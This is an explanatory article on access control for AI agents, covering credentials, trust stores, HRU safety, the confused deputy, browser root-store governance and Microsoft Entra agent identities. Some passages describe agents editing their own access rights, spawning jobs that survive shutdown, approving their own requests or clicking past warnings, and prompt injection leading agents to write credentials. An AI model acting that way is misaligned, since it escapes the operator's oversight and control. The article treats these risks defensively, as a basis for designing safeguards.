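# Who may write credentials and change trust entries in AI agent systems

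## Credentials, trust stores and the right to change them

Access control determines which users and programs may do what. It relies on credentials, which prove who is making a request, and on stored decisions about whom and what a system will accept. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems through tools, under rules set by its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. The agent depends on both credentials and stored decisions whenever it reads a mailbox, runs a command or calls a paid service. Most questions about access concern what a program may do with the rights it has. Who may change those rights is a separate question, which computer scientists had posed by the early 1970s. It matters for agents because the tools that make them useful can often reach the files and consoles where their rights are set.

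### Basic terms

A credential is a secret or signed token that proves identity or authority, such as a password or an access token. Another common credential is the API key, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines as a static credential that identifies a program or agent to an outside service. "Static" means that the key works until someone cancels it. For example, a developer who signs up for a mapping or payment service receives a long string of characters, and the service generally treats anyone who presents that string as the developer.

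A trust store is the stored list of keys, parties or rules that a system accepts without further approval, and each item on the list is a trust entry. Web browsers rely on a list of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. When a customer opens a bank's page, the browser checks that the bank's certificate leads back to an authority on the list. Adding an authority makes the browser accept that authority's certificates for websites in general, including the bank's. Coding agents, which edit and run software on a developer's machine, often have a simpler trust store, a list of commands that they may run without a prompt. An entry that permits a kind of command is an allow rule, and one that refuses it is a deny rule. A developer might add an allow rule for the project's tests to avoid approving them many times a day. If the rule covered every command,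 the agent could reach whatever the developer's account can reach.

Policy is the set of rules a system uses to decide whether an action is permitted. The distinction between policy and trust stores is not sharp. A rule that payroll changes need a second signature is policy, and the list of people whose signatures count is a trust store, but someone who can edit either one can get a payroll change approved.

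*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which decides whether the request is allowed. An agent with a valid credential can still lack the authority for the action it requests.

### Four powers over a credential

"Having access" to a credential can mean four things. Using a credential means causing a request to go out under it. Holding it means possessing the secret itself, and so being able to copy it elsewhere. A program can use a key without holding it if a separate service, called a credential broker, keeps the key and attaches it to outgoing requests. Writing a credential means creating, storing or replacing it, or widening what it permits. An administrator who presses a "replace key" button in a password vault has written a credential, possibly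 without ever reading or using it. The fourth kind of access is approving the write. In a two-person firm, the approver and the writer are usually the same person.

The power of holding is mostly irrelevant to trust entries, since nobody needs to keep a list of certificate authorities secret, but the other three powers still apply. The right to change credentials, trust entries or policy is an administrative right, distinct from the right to act under them.

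The damage from a misused right stays within that right, but an agent that can write credentials can create rights that nobody granted. If an agent may make payments of up to 100 euros and someone misleads it, it can make bad payments up to that limit until the operator notices and withdraws the right. If the agent may also create payment keys, it can make a second key with a higher limit. That key keeps working after the task ends and the agent's own access expires, even if the operator shuts the agent down. Some uses are still worse than some writes. Deleting a customer database is a use, while renewing a key on the same terms is a fairly harmless write.

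### One cell in the access matrix

The standard way to represent such rights is the access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes it as a table with a row for each domain (roughly, each context in which a program runs) and a column for each protected object. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Domains are also objects, so the same table can include rights over other programs.

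Take one operator, one agent and two databases, with a column for the matrix itself:

| | Test database | Payroll database | The matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | read, write | read, write | edit |
| Agent | read, write | none | none |

If the operator carelessly gives the agent "write" on payroll, the agent can corrupt the payroll records. The operator can repair this in an afternoon by restoring a backup and deleting the entry that granted the access.

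Suppose instead that the operator, tired of granting access to one test table after another, puts "edit" in the agent's last cell. The agent still has no right over payroll. It can, however, enter "read" and "write" in its own payroll cell. It can strike out the operator's rights. It can also add a row for a new background job and give that job everything, so that the job carries on after the operator stops the agent:

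| | Test database | Payroll database | The matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | none | none | none |
| Agent | read, write | read, write | edit |
| Background job | read, write | read, write | edit |

Changing one cell in the matrix was enough, although a real operator could probably still cut the power or reinstall from backup, which the matrix does not cover. An agent can start this process without being hostile. If its task fails because it lacks access and it can grant itself that access, doing so is the next step in the task.

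Lampson's own rights are more specific than "edit". A domain with "owner" access to an object can add rights to any row, but only in that object's column. A domain with "control" over another domain can remove rights from that domain's row. Each ordinary right may also carry a copy flag, and a domain that doesn't own the object can pass on a right to it only if that right's flag is set. Lampson included the flag because a subordinate program with bugs could otherwise give away access to other people's objects. He noted that these rules still don't let a domain stop its subordinate from accepting rights from a third party, for instance to cheat on a test. He suggested a further right, "augment", which anyone would need before adding to the subordinate's row.

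### Whether a right can spread

The danger is easy to see in a matrix this small, but Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) showed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* how quickly it becomes hard to see. They asked whether a user named O'Hara could in any way reach file X. Looking up O'Hara's present rights answers only part of the question. One also has to check whether O'Hara can change the file's access list, then whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on upwards.

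*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) defined this question precisely. Its protection system consists of a matrix and a fixed set of commands. Each command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, runs a short list of primitive operations. These operations enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (an active party with its own row) or an object. For example, an owner shares a file through a command that enters "read" in a friend's cell for the file if the owner's cell for it contains "own". A command *leaks* a right *r* when it enters *r* in a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is *unsafe* for *r* if some sequence of commands ends in such a leak, and otherwise it is *safe*.

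A leak in this sense is often harmless, since all sharing consists of leaks. To make the test informative, Harrison and colleagues advise deleting from the matrix any subjects trusted not to pass the right on. In an agent system, the operator would delete its own row, keep the agent's row, and ask whether the right could still appear in a cell that lacked it.

Harrison and colleagues' main result is that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof uses access rights to build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer (a strip of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time and a table of rules). Each cell becomes a subject that "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject whose cell the head is reading.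 Each rule becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the head runs past the end of the strip, the command also creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A general test for safety could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues also show that, for one particular set of commands, no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

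The theorem does not rule out proving a particular matrix safe or finding a method for a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation, though they considered that class too restricted to be of much use, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard that restricted case is. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. Safety is still undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands never take anything away, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman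 Model*.

Create commands matter most to an operator of agents because the safety question becomes decidable without them, although Harrison and colleagues show that answering it can still require a great deal of computation. An agent has create commands if it can register service accounts, issue keys or start sub-agents with their own identities. It is sensible to keep the set of administrative commands an agent can use small enough for a person to reason through them all, because no general-purpose checker will make up for a large set.

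### Limits on administrators

Someone still has to be able to change the matrix. Saltzer and Schroeder compared two arrangements. Under self control, each object's access list names the people who may alter that list. If only one person is named on a budget file and that person falls ill, nobody else can open it. Under hierarchical control, a higher-level list governs changes to each lower one, so a department head can step in. However, anyone who may modify access at one point in the tree can grant themselves access to everything beneath it.

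They objected that such authority, as described, is unchecked, unlike authority in most human institutions. A bank manager, for example, may pay out on a lost passbook only after advertising the loss in a newspaper. One remedy they described, which others had already suggested in various forms, was to attach a rule to each access list that takes effect whenever someone tries to change the list. The system might do one of four things, which are still recognisably the options fifty years later: log the name of the person making the change, hold the change for a day, wait until a second person attempts the same change, or wait for a signal from one designated party.

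Administrative role models limit what administrators may do. In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles such as "engineer", and people acquire them by joining the role. The earlier RBAC96 model had separate administrative roles for managing the ordinary ones. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) adds relations that limit what each administrative role may do. The expression can_assign(*x*, *y*, {*a*, *b*, *c*}) means that a member of administrative role *x* may put a user into role *a*, *b* or *c* if the user's existing roles satisfy condition *y*. In the paper's example, Alice is the security officer for one engineering project. She can make Bob, who already belongs to the engineering department, a production engineer on that project. She can't make him project lead, and she can't add Charlie, who is outside the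 department, to the project. Her right to add people to a role doesn't let her change the role's permissions.

Sandhu and colleagues thought a second tier of administrative roles, to manage the first, was unnecessary. They left that power with a chief security officer, so final authority rests with a person. But their definition of a user covers "a human being or an autonomous agent", and nothing in the model itself prevents an agent from holding an administrative role. An operator who wants to prevent this must add a rule.

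### Separation of duties

Alice can still make a mistake, or believe a forged email, while acting within her limits. Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive change. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a company cheque that needs both an accounting clerk and an account manager. They also show why the rule helps an organisation delegate. Once it has declared two roles mutually exclusive, it can let junior officers assign people to roles without fear that someone will end up in both. The idea comes from commerce. *Commercial Security* recounts that Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses need correct records more than secret ones, and named separation of function as an important way to keep records correct. Trust stores fit this description, since wrong entries do far more harm than leaked ones.

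Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people or programs can keep the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. This protection depends on keeping the keys separate. If an agent runs under its operator's login, and approval requires only a click from that login, the agent may be able to supply both keys by approving its own request.

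### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with rights that it properly holds. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The staff gave a compiler a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

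Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to every file in that directory, since some user may have a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating indefinitely. He concludes that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, and had no way to indicate which it meant to use for a given file. This makes it a confused deputy, a program induced to use its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without having it. Hardy's diagnosis is sound even without his further view that capabilities must be the foundation of a system and not an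 addition to it, which comes from an interested party, since he worked for Key Logic, a company that built a system on this principle.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but by Hardy's account it became wrong when the staff added the licence for a different job, the usage statistics. That grant of authority made the code dangerous, and finding this out beforehand would have meant checking every place where the compiler wrote a file.

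### What AI agents add

Hardy's compiler took one piece of outside text, a file name, in a fixed place. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and any sentence in them may work as an instruction. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent later retrieves and the agent carries them out. They place agents on several scales of flexibility. The most flexible agents accept arbitrary outside data, choose their own sequence of steps and can alter the systems around them. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the human at the top of the chain. They also point out that the user who asked for the task, the party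 choosing an action, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. If that authority includes administrative rights, the injected instructions can cause the agent to create a permanent credential or trust entry.

Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that existing identity management systems cannot enforce task-specific limits at the speed agents work, and that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to a result nobody approved. The mechanism is plausible, but their paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure how often this happens. It also gives loose figures for the ratio of non-human to human identities, with "more than 80 to 1" in one passage and as much as 144 to 1 in another. One of the remedies they favour is zero standing privilege, which gives an agent access only for the length of a task. That deals with leftover access, but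 something has to issue the access each time, and whoever controls the issuer can write credentials.

Agents can also draft changes for a person to approve. This formally preserves separation of duties, but the person may be relying on a summary written by the same agent that proposed the change, and may have many such requests to review that day. The approver can ask for the exact text of the change, and the system can make the approval valid for that text only and for one use (a bound approval). Otherwise, the agent or someone else could alter the change after the person approves it and before it takes effect.

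The most direct precedent for keeping agents away from administrative rights is Saltzer and Schroeder's advice about "borrowed programs", meaning complex software from a supplier the manager does not control. They worried more about running such software safely on real data than about disloyal staff. Their strictest answer was to let the borrowed program work with the data but deny it permission to change access lists, both on existing files and on files it creates. An agent under that rule can still do a great deal of work, but it can't widen its own access or do tasks that require changing permissions, such as setting up accounts for a new employee.

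### Five questions

Five questions show how a system divides the power to write credentials and change trust entries: who proposes a change, who approves it, who makes it, what is recorded, and how it is undone.

A system can let anyone propose a change, even a compromised agent, if the later steps are sound. Separation of duties succeeds or fails at approval, where the useful detail is what the approver actually sees. The party that carries out the write should be considered separately because it needs administrative rights however careful the approval was, which makes it a natural target for a confused deputy attack. The record should let someone reconstruct the change without relying on the agent's account of it. At a minimum, it should include the identity of each party and the exact content of the entry before and after the change.

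Undoing a change takes more than deleting the entry. In the model of Harrison and colleagues, the command that removes a right clears it from one cell of the matrix. The matrix doesn't record who made an entry or on what authority, so any rights the agent passed on before the removal remain. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that systems often store the result of an earlier check to save time, and keep relying on it unless someone updates the stored copy. An operator who wants to reverse a bad credential write therefore has to find everything created under that credential, which is possible only if the system kept records from the start.

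## Browser root stores: a trust store with published rules for admission and removal

A web browser's list of trusted certificate authorities is called a root store. It is unusual among trust stores because the organisations that maintain it publish their rules and debate changes publicly. Each entry is a root certificate, a small file containing the public half of an authority's signing key. The authority keeps the private half secret and uses it, usually through intermediate certificates, to sign websites' certificates. The browser checks a website by following these signatures from the site's certificate up to a root on the list.

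An ordinary root isn't limited to particular websites, so whoever controls its private key can write credentials for any site, including a bank's. If a thief copies the key, or the authority doesn't check carefully who is requesting a credential, an impostor who can also divert the bank's customers to a fake site can collect their passwords while the browser shows a padlock.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each keep a root store. Chrome used the operating system's root store until 2022, when Google began moving the browser to its own.

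### How a root gets in

An authority that wants a new root in Chrome or Firefox first generates the key pair in front of an auditor. From then on it needs an audit every year, with no gaps between the periods covered. The authority hires its own auditors, which is a weakness. Under the Mozilla Root Store Policy, Mozilla can reject an audit and demand another from a different firm, at the authority's expense.

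A certificate authority applies through the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several browser makers share. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) describes the steps for Chrome. The authority obtains access to the database, enters its audits, policy documents and test websites, and submits a formal request. Google's staff check that the application is complete and meets the minimum requirements. A public discussion follows, lasting six weeks according to Wilson's *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (2026). Google then reviews all the information in detail, including anything raised in the discussion, and tells the applicant its decision.

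To be included in Chrome's root store, a root must offer Chrome's users value that exceeds the risk of including it. Google applies this test at its sole discretion and accepts no obligation to justify the result. At Mozilla, a designated "module owner" and a group of peers decide. Mozilla promises a public process and charges no fee, but it reserves the right not to explain a decision. An applicant can appeal within the project, to a committee that oversees Firefox's technical leadership.

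An approved root reaches users in a software update. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a tool that updates Chrome's root store separately from the browser, normally about once a quarter. Most copies of Chrome receive each update within a day of its release, without any action by the user.

Separation of duties mostly holds here, since the certificate authority proposes a root and the browser maker approves it. Google is an exception because it also runs an authority, Google Trust Services, whose roots are in Chrome's store. The public discussion and the shared database at least let outsiders compare how Google treats its own authority with how it treats competitors.

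### How Entrust lost its place

Entrust had been a public certificate authority for more than two decades when it misread the rules for "extended validation" certificates, which attest a company's legal identity as well as its web address. Industry rules required it to revoke the faulty certificates within five days, but it gave some customers extensions. Mozilla (2024) found that Entrust had also deliberately kept issuing certificates it knew to be faulty.

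Mozilla considered the original errors relatively minor. Earlier incidents on its list were similar, such as 395 certificates with "NA" where a state or province belonged. It was more troubled by the resemblance to 2020, when Entrust had handled comparable errors badly and promised to revoke on time in future. Mozilla asked for a public report by 7 June 2024, with root causes, a timeline and measurable targets. Readers of its mailing list then examined the report closely. One identified seven promises from 2020 and matched several to items that Entrust was again listing as planned improvements. Another complaint was that Entrust had marked a new "change control board" as complete without explaining what the board would decide.

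Google acted first, on 27 June 2024, when Dickson (2024) announced on behalf of the Chrome Root Program that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. His post, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, listed nine kinds of failure, including wilful breaches of the rules, late or incomplete reports and a habit of blaming others, and linked to the incident reports behind them. Entrust had by then submitted a second, revised report, which the programme found only superficially better.

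Entrust hardly disputed the facts. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) acknowledged the misreading, the unauthorised extensions and the unfinished commitments, though he described the later errors as unrelated to security. He asked for patience while the company reorganised its compliance work. Google and Entrust disagreed about whether Entrust should get another chance, and on 31 July Mozilla decided, as Google had, that it should not. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) wrote that the new commitments did not differ meaningfully from the ones Entrust had broken.

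The evidence that Entrust had behaved poorly was strong, since much of it came from the company's own public filings. There was little evidence of harm, and neither Dickson nor Wilson described an impostor obtaining a certificate. The browser makers removed Entrust because they no longer trusted it to respond properly to a serious failure. That is a reasonable ground for removal, but it depends heavily on judgement.

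Deleting the roots immediately would have broken every site that relied on them, so both programmes set a cut-off date. Chrome would keep accepting certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, and would show a warning page for later ones. Chrome takes the issue date from a timestamp that a public certificate log adds, so Entrust could not simply choose it. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) also gave site owners a command for testing the change beforehand.

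Firefox set its cutoff at 30 November and relied on the date written in the certificate. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, objected that an authority can backdate that field, but still thought the method useful for retiring an authority that was not immediately dangerous. No certificate could last longer than 398 days, so the last certificates Firefox still accepted would expire by early January 2026, and Mozilla could then delete the roots without breaking sites.

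Ayer's larger complaint was about programs outside the browser. Many use copies of Mozilla's list, and the usual file format for those copies has no field for a cut-off date. He found that most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates and some would reject the old ones too, whereas Mozilla had decided to reject only the new ones.

Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, and stopped issuing website certificates from its own roots in March 2025. Sectigo later acquired two of the roots and, in its transition plan (2026), asked Mozilla to end their use for websites, which Mozilla did in Firefox 151. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes* (Wilson, 2026) scheduled four more of the affected roots for deletion, nearly two years after the process began.

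### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both programmes have since limited what a root can be used for and for how long. Roots that Mozilla has added since 15 March 2025 can be trusted for websites or for email, but not both. Both programmes are phasing out website roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) will normally limit each owner to two roots from September 2027, and requires authorities to support automatic certificate issue and renewal from March 2027. Automation reduces the disruption that revocation causes customers, which was Entrust's reason for delaying it.

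Mozilla also tightened its supervision. Version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 1 July 2026, bars new applications for roots with keys more than five years old, as Chrome's does. For audit periods that start from July 2027, authorities will also have to obtain a report on how their auditors tested each control, since an ordinary audit report shows little of this (Mozilla, *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*).

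Removals from browser root stores continue. Google began blocking new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary on 1 August 2025. After a notice from Google, the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional (2026) accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026 for one group of its certificates and did not seek an exemption.

A case from August 2026 shows how trust can spread from an approved root. The Japanese authority SECOM (2026) used a root that Chrome already trusted to sign another of its own roots. Another organisation, JPRS, was already running authorities beneath that second root, so certificates from those authorities now led back to a root that Chrome trusted. Google told SECOM that it had in effect added JPRS's authorities to the Chrome Root Store without permission. This is a leak in the sense of Harrison and colleagues, since one signature gave an unreviewed party the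 right to vouch for websites. Google's policy requires approval before such a signature, but SECOM could sign without it, so Google could only object afterwards and ask for a public incident report.

### Who should decide

Netlock and Firmaprofesional also appear on official European lists of supervised providers. Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity, national authorities supervise companies that issue "qualified" certificates. Article 45, as amended by Regulation 2024/1183, requires browser makers to recognise qualified website certificates and display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way, and it bars additional mandatory requirements for these certificates. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautions when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must then notify the European Commission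 and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

Supporters of the rule object that a few companies, most of them American, can end a European authority's business in website certificates at their own discretion, and the authority has little recourse. A public supervisor, by contrast, acts under a statute, and its decisions can be challenged in court. Supporters also wanted people to see who owns a website, after the main browsers stopped displaying company names prominently in 2019. Their case is stronger because Google both judges certificate authorities and competes with them.

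Mozilla campaigned against the proposal, and several hundred scientists signed an open letter against it in 2023. They feared that any member state could get a certificate authority into every browser, that a government controlling such an authority could intercept traffic across the EU, and that browser makers would be slow to stop it. The best precedent for their concern is DigiNotar, a Dutch authority under official supervision. In 2011 an intruder there issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used the Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar's roots within days of learning about the false certificates.

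The final law includes a recital (an explanatory passage) that preserves browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they think best. Browsers could then keep two lists, their own for encrypted connections and the European one for displaying the site owner's name. This would answer most of the security objection, but a recital has less legal force than an article, so much depends on how courts and the Commission interpret "recognise". If the word covers encryption, it would probably be much harder for browsers to remove a qualified provider as they removed Entrust, because the case against Entrust rested on broken promises and not on a security breach.

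### The local exception

These rules govern only the default list, and a root added locally can override them on that machine. Browsers accept local roots because companies need certificates for internal sites that no public authority would sign. Chrome on Windows automatically picks up roots from several of the system's own stores. After the Entrust decision, Google suggested that businesses could install an Entrust root locally and carry on as before.

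In 2014 and early 2015, Lenovo sold consumer laptops with a preinstalled advertising program called Superfish. To insert adverts into encrypted pages, the program added its own root to the Windows store, intercepted connections, and replaced each site's certificate with one it had signed itself. Every laptop had the same root and private key, and the key was stored in the program. In February 2015 a security researcher extracted the key and quickly found the password protecting it. Anyone with the key could then impersonate a bank to someone using one of these laptops on, say, a café's wireless network. Uninstalling Superfish left the root in place, so Lenovo and Microsoft distributed tools to delete it.

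An AI agent with administrator rights can install a root certificate, as Superfish's installer did, and may do so for an innocent reason. If a developer asks an agent to stop the browser warning about a test site, installing a local root is a standard fix. The agent may not even need administrator rights, because Chrome on Windows also trusts roots in the current user's store. Windows normally shows a warning before adding a root there, but an agent that controls the screen may be able to click "Yes".

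For connections that use QUIC, a newer network protocol, Chrome follows local decisions to remove trust but ignores local decisions to add it. An operator could do the same with an agent by letting it freely add rules that deny access, but not rules that allow it.

### The five questions applied to root stores

| | Public admission | Public removal | Local addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The authority | The authority or the browser maker | Any person or program with enough rights on the machine |
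| Who approves? | The browser maker, after public discussion | The browser maker | Often nobody else |
| Who carries it out? | The browser maker, in an update | The browser maker, in an update | The same person or program |
| What is the record? | Application, audits and discussion | Incident reports and an announcement | An entry in the machine's own store |
| How can it be undone? | A cut-off date, then deletion | A new application, or a local override | Deleting the root, if someone notices it |

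The public process depends on conditions that agents' operators rarely have. Mozilla (2025) counted only 29 pending requests in March 2025, none at the public discussion stage. Each can wait for months while specialists read the audits, and some are volunteers who remember what an applicant promised four years earlier. A developer working with a coding agent may face 29 permission requests in a day, with seconds to review each and nobody else checking them. Slow removal was also workable for Entrust's certificates because nobody was exploiting them, but an operator who finds a key that an agent created without permission can't wait 398 days for it to expire.

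## Microsoft Entra: administrator roles for agent identities, and an agent that proposes access policy

A company directory is an organisation's central list of staff accounts, groups and programs, and of what each may do. Microsoft Entra ID is one such directory, and each organisation that uses it has its own instance, called a tenant. The organisation decides who may add entries to its tenant, without the public discussion that takes place before a new root certificate is added to a browser. Microsoft has given AI agents their own type of entry, Entra Agent ID. It also offers an AI agent that proposes changes to the rules for signing in.

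### How Entra represents an agent

Entra represents programs as service principals, identities that can sign in, hold roles and receive permissions much as a person's account does. An agent identity is a special kind of service principal that is always created from a template called an agent identity blueprint. Templates suit large numbers of agents, and Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million since May in Agent 365, its product for managing them.

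The blueprint holds the credentials, while each agent identity holds its own permissions. Anyone who steals a blueprint's credentials may therefore affect every agent made from it (Compass Security, 2026). If a company's forty invoice agents share a blueprint, the company has one set of credentials to protect, but its theft exposes all forty agents.

According to Microsoft, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in a tenant. Creating an identity is the kind of command that makes the safety question of Harrison and colleagues hard, and a program can issue it with no administrator present. The new agent may have permissions from the start, because an administrator can make a blueprint's permissions inheritable. Under one setting, agents also receive permissions that an administrator adds to the blueprint later. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* recommends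 starting with an explicit list instead. It also warns that the tenant's sign-in rules don't apply when a blueprint requests a token to create agents.

Every new blueprint and agent identity needs a sponsor, the person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Owners are optional. They handle technical administration and can change settings, manage credentials and appoint other owners. Microsoft lets a program be an owner so that a management service can modify or delete agents without human intervention.

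Sponsors have deliberately weaker powers. They can disable an agent, change its sponsors, or "soft-delete" it, which someone else can reverse. They can't re-enable a disabled agent. Microsoft's documentation previously listed that as a sponsor power, but *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a machine-written summary of the documentation edit, recorded a correction in September.

One person can be both owner and sponsor, so the two roles don't guarantee a separation of duties. The creator of a blueprint automatically becomes its owner, and Microsoft says creators often sponsor agents they haven't yet published. Owners can also add and remove sponsors, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. If a product manager who sponsors an agent stops it, the developer who owns it can start it again and appoint a sponsor who is less likely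 to object.

### Who may do what

Two roles exist specifically for this work, Agent ID Developer and Agent ID Administrator. Older, broader roles control most permissions:

| Action | Who may do it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Create a blueprint | Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator; any user, if the tenant allows it | It needs a sponsor |
| Create an agent identity | Either of those roles, an owner of the blueprint, or a service that uses the blueprint's credentials | It needs a sponsor |
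| Add a credential | Agent ID Administrator; Agent ID Developer for federated credentials; owners, with some doubt about secrets and certificates | The credential belongs to the blueprint, so all its agents depend on it |
| Grant permissions | Privileged Role Administrator, for an agent acting on its own; Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator, for an agent acting for a user; users, for some access to their own data | Microsoft blocks some permissions for every agent |
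| Disable an agent | Sponsor, owner, Agent ID Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator | A sponsor can't re-enable it |

The strongest separation is between creating an agent and granting it permissions across the tenant. A developer can build a blueprint but needs a Privileged Role Administrator to grant its agents permissions such as reading every employee's profile. An agent can also request more access for itself through an access package, a bundle of rights with its own approval process.

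The rules for credentials are less clear. Microsoft requires the Agent ID Administrator role to add a secret or certificate, but it also describes owners as able to manage credentials, without mentioning this restriction. An organisation that relies on the restriction should test it in its own tenant.

An Agent ID Developer may add a federated credential, which makes Entra accept tokens from a named outside system, such as a GitHub workflow. Microsoft prefers this method because there is no stored secret to steal. A federated credential is also a trust entry, so anyone who controls the named workflow can sign in as the blueprint. The developer role therefore carries considerable power over whom the tenant trusts.

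Microsoft also limits agents' permissions in ways that customers can't override. An agent can't become a Global Administrator, for example, and nobody can give it permission to manage all applications or all user accounts. In June 2026, the roles Microsoft listed as open to agents included Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which cover a company's email and shared files. They did not include Agent ID Administrator, Agent ID Developer or Conditional Access Administrator, the role that manages sign-in policy. At that time agents couldn't hold custom roles, which customers assemble themselves. By November they could, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a collection of machine-written summaries of documentation changes. How strict the limits still are presumably depends on which rights Microsoft lets an agent's custom role contain.

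The restrictions on agent identities apply to agents that sign in under their own identities. Microsoft also documents a setup procedure in which a coding agent, such as GitHub Copilot, creates the blueprint, configures its credentials and creates the agent identities for a developer. If the coding agent uses the developer's login, those restrictions don't limit it. The coding agent is then writing credentials for other agents, and the developer decides how closely to review each step.

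### A role that reached beyond agents

In March 2026 the security company Silverfort reported to Microsoft that the Agent ID Administrator role had too much power. According to Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, someone with the role could become the owner of service principals unrelated to agents. An owner can add credentials, so the role's holder could sign in as the service principal and use all its permissions. If the service principal could administer the whole tenant, the role's holder could too, even though the role was meant only for managing agents.

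Microsoft changed the role so that its holders can no longer assign owners to non-agent service principals. The fix had reached all of Microsoft's cloud environments by 9 April, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported. Silverfort says Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and paid a reward for the report. Silverfort demonstrated the problem with a test account and described no real attack.

Silverfort attributes the error to a check that was meant for agent identities but didn't exclude other service principals, which share the same underlying type. The error is easy to miss when looking only at what a role can do directly. The role let its holder change who owned a backup program, for example, and through ownership change the program's credentials, even though it gave no direct right to use the program's permissions. Answering Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara requires tracing this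 kind of chain, in which one right lets its holder change other rights.

About 99% of the tenants Silverfort examined had at least one service principal with high privileges, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Silverfort sells identity security and examined its own customers, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. It found that few organisations had assigned the role yet, which probably kept the practical risk small. The documentation marked the role as privileged but Entra's administration pages didn't, so an administrator might have assigned it with little thought.

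### An agent that proposes sign-in policy

Conditional Access is Entra's set of rules for signing in. One policy might require administrators to confirm their identity with a second device, and another might block old email programs that don't support that check. A tenant can build up dozens of overlapping policies, and new employees or applications may not fall under any of them.

Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent looks for these gaps. It runs every 24 hours and, by default, checks users and applications that have joined the tenant since the day before against the existing policies. It suggests creating new policies, adding to old ones, and merging those that are nearly identical. In late 2025, Microsoft limited each run to 150 users, 100 applications and four pairs of similar policies.

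Since mid-2026, the agent has also used threat information from Microsoft Defender, the company's security software. According to *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), an administrator can act on a suggestion based on Defender alerts even without permission to open them. The approver may therefore see the proposed rule and the agent's reason for it, but not the alerts that support it.

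By default, the agent can create a new policy by itself only in report-only mode. Entra then logs what the policy would have done at each sign-in, but doesn't enforce it. Suppose the agent proposes a second-device check for all warehouse staff. After a week, an administrator might see in the log that the check would have locked out a shared scanner that has no second device, and exclude the scanner before switching the policy on. Directions on Microsoft (2025) described the results as a graph of successes and failures over time, with individual sign-ins to examine. It also warned that report-only policies can cause endless prompts on Apple and Android devices.

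By default, Microsoft's agent can create a report-only policy without approval, but an administrator can change this setting to require it. Microsoft says that changes to existing policies always need explicit approval. It is sensible to apply the strictest rule to these changes because merging two policies can remove a protection that people already rely on, whereas a new report-only policy adds no protection until someone enforces it.

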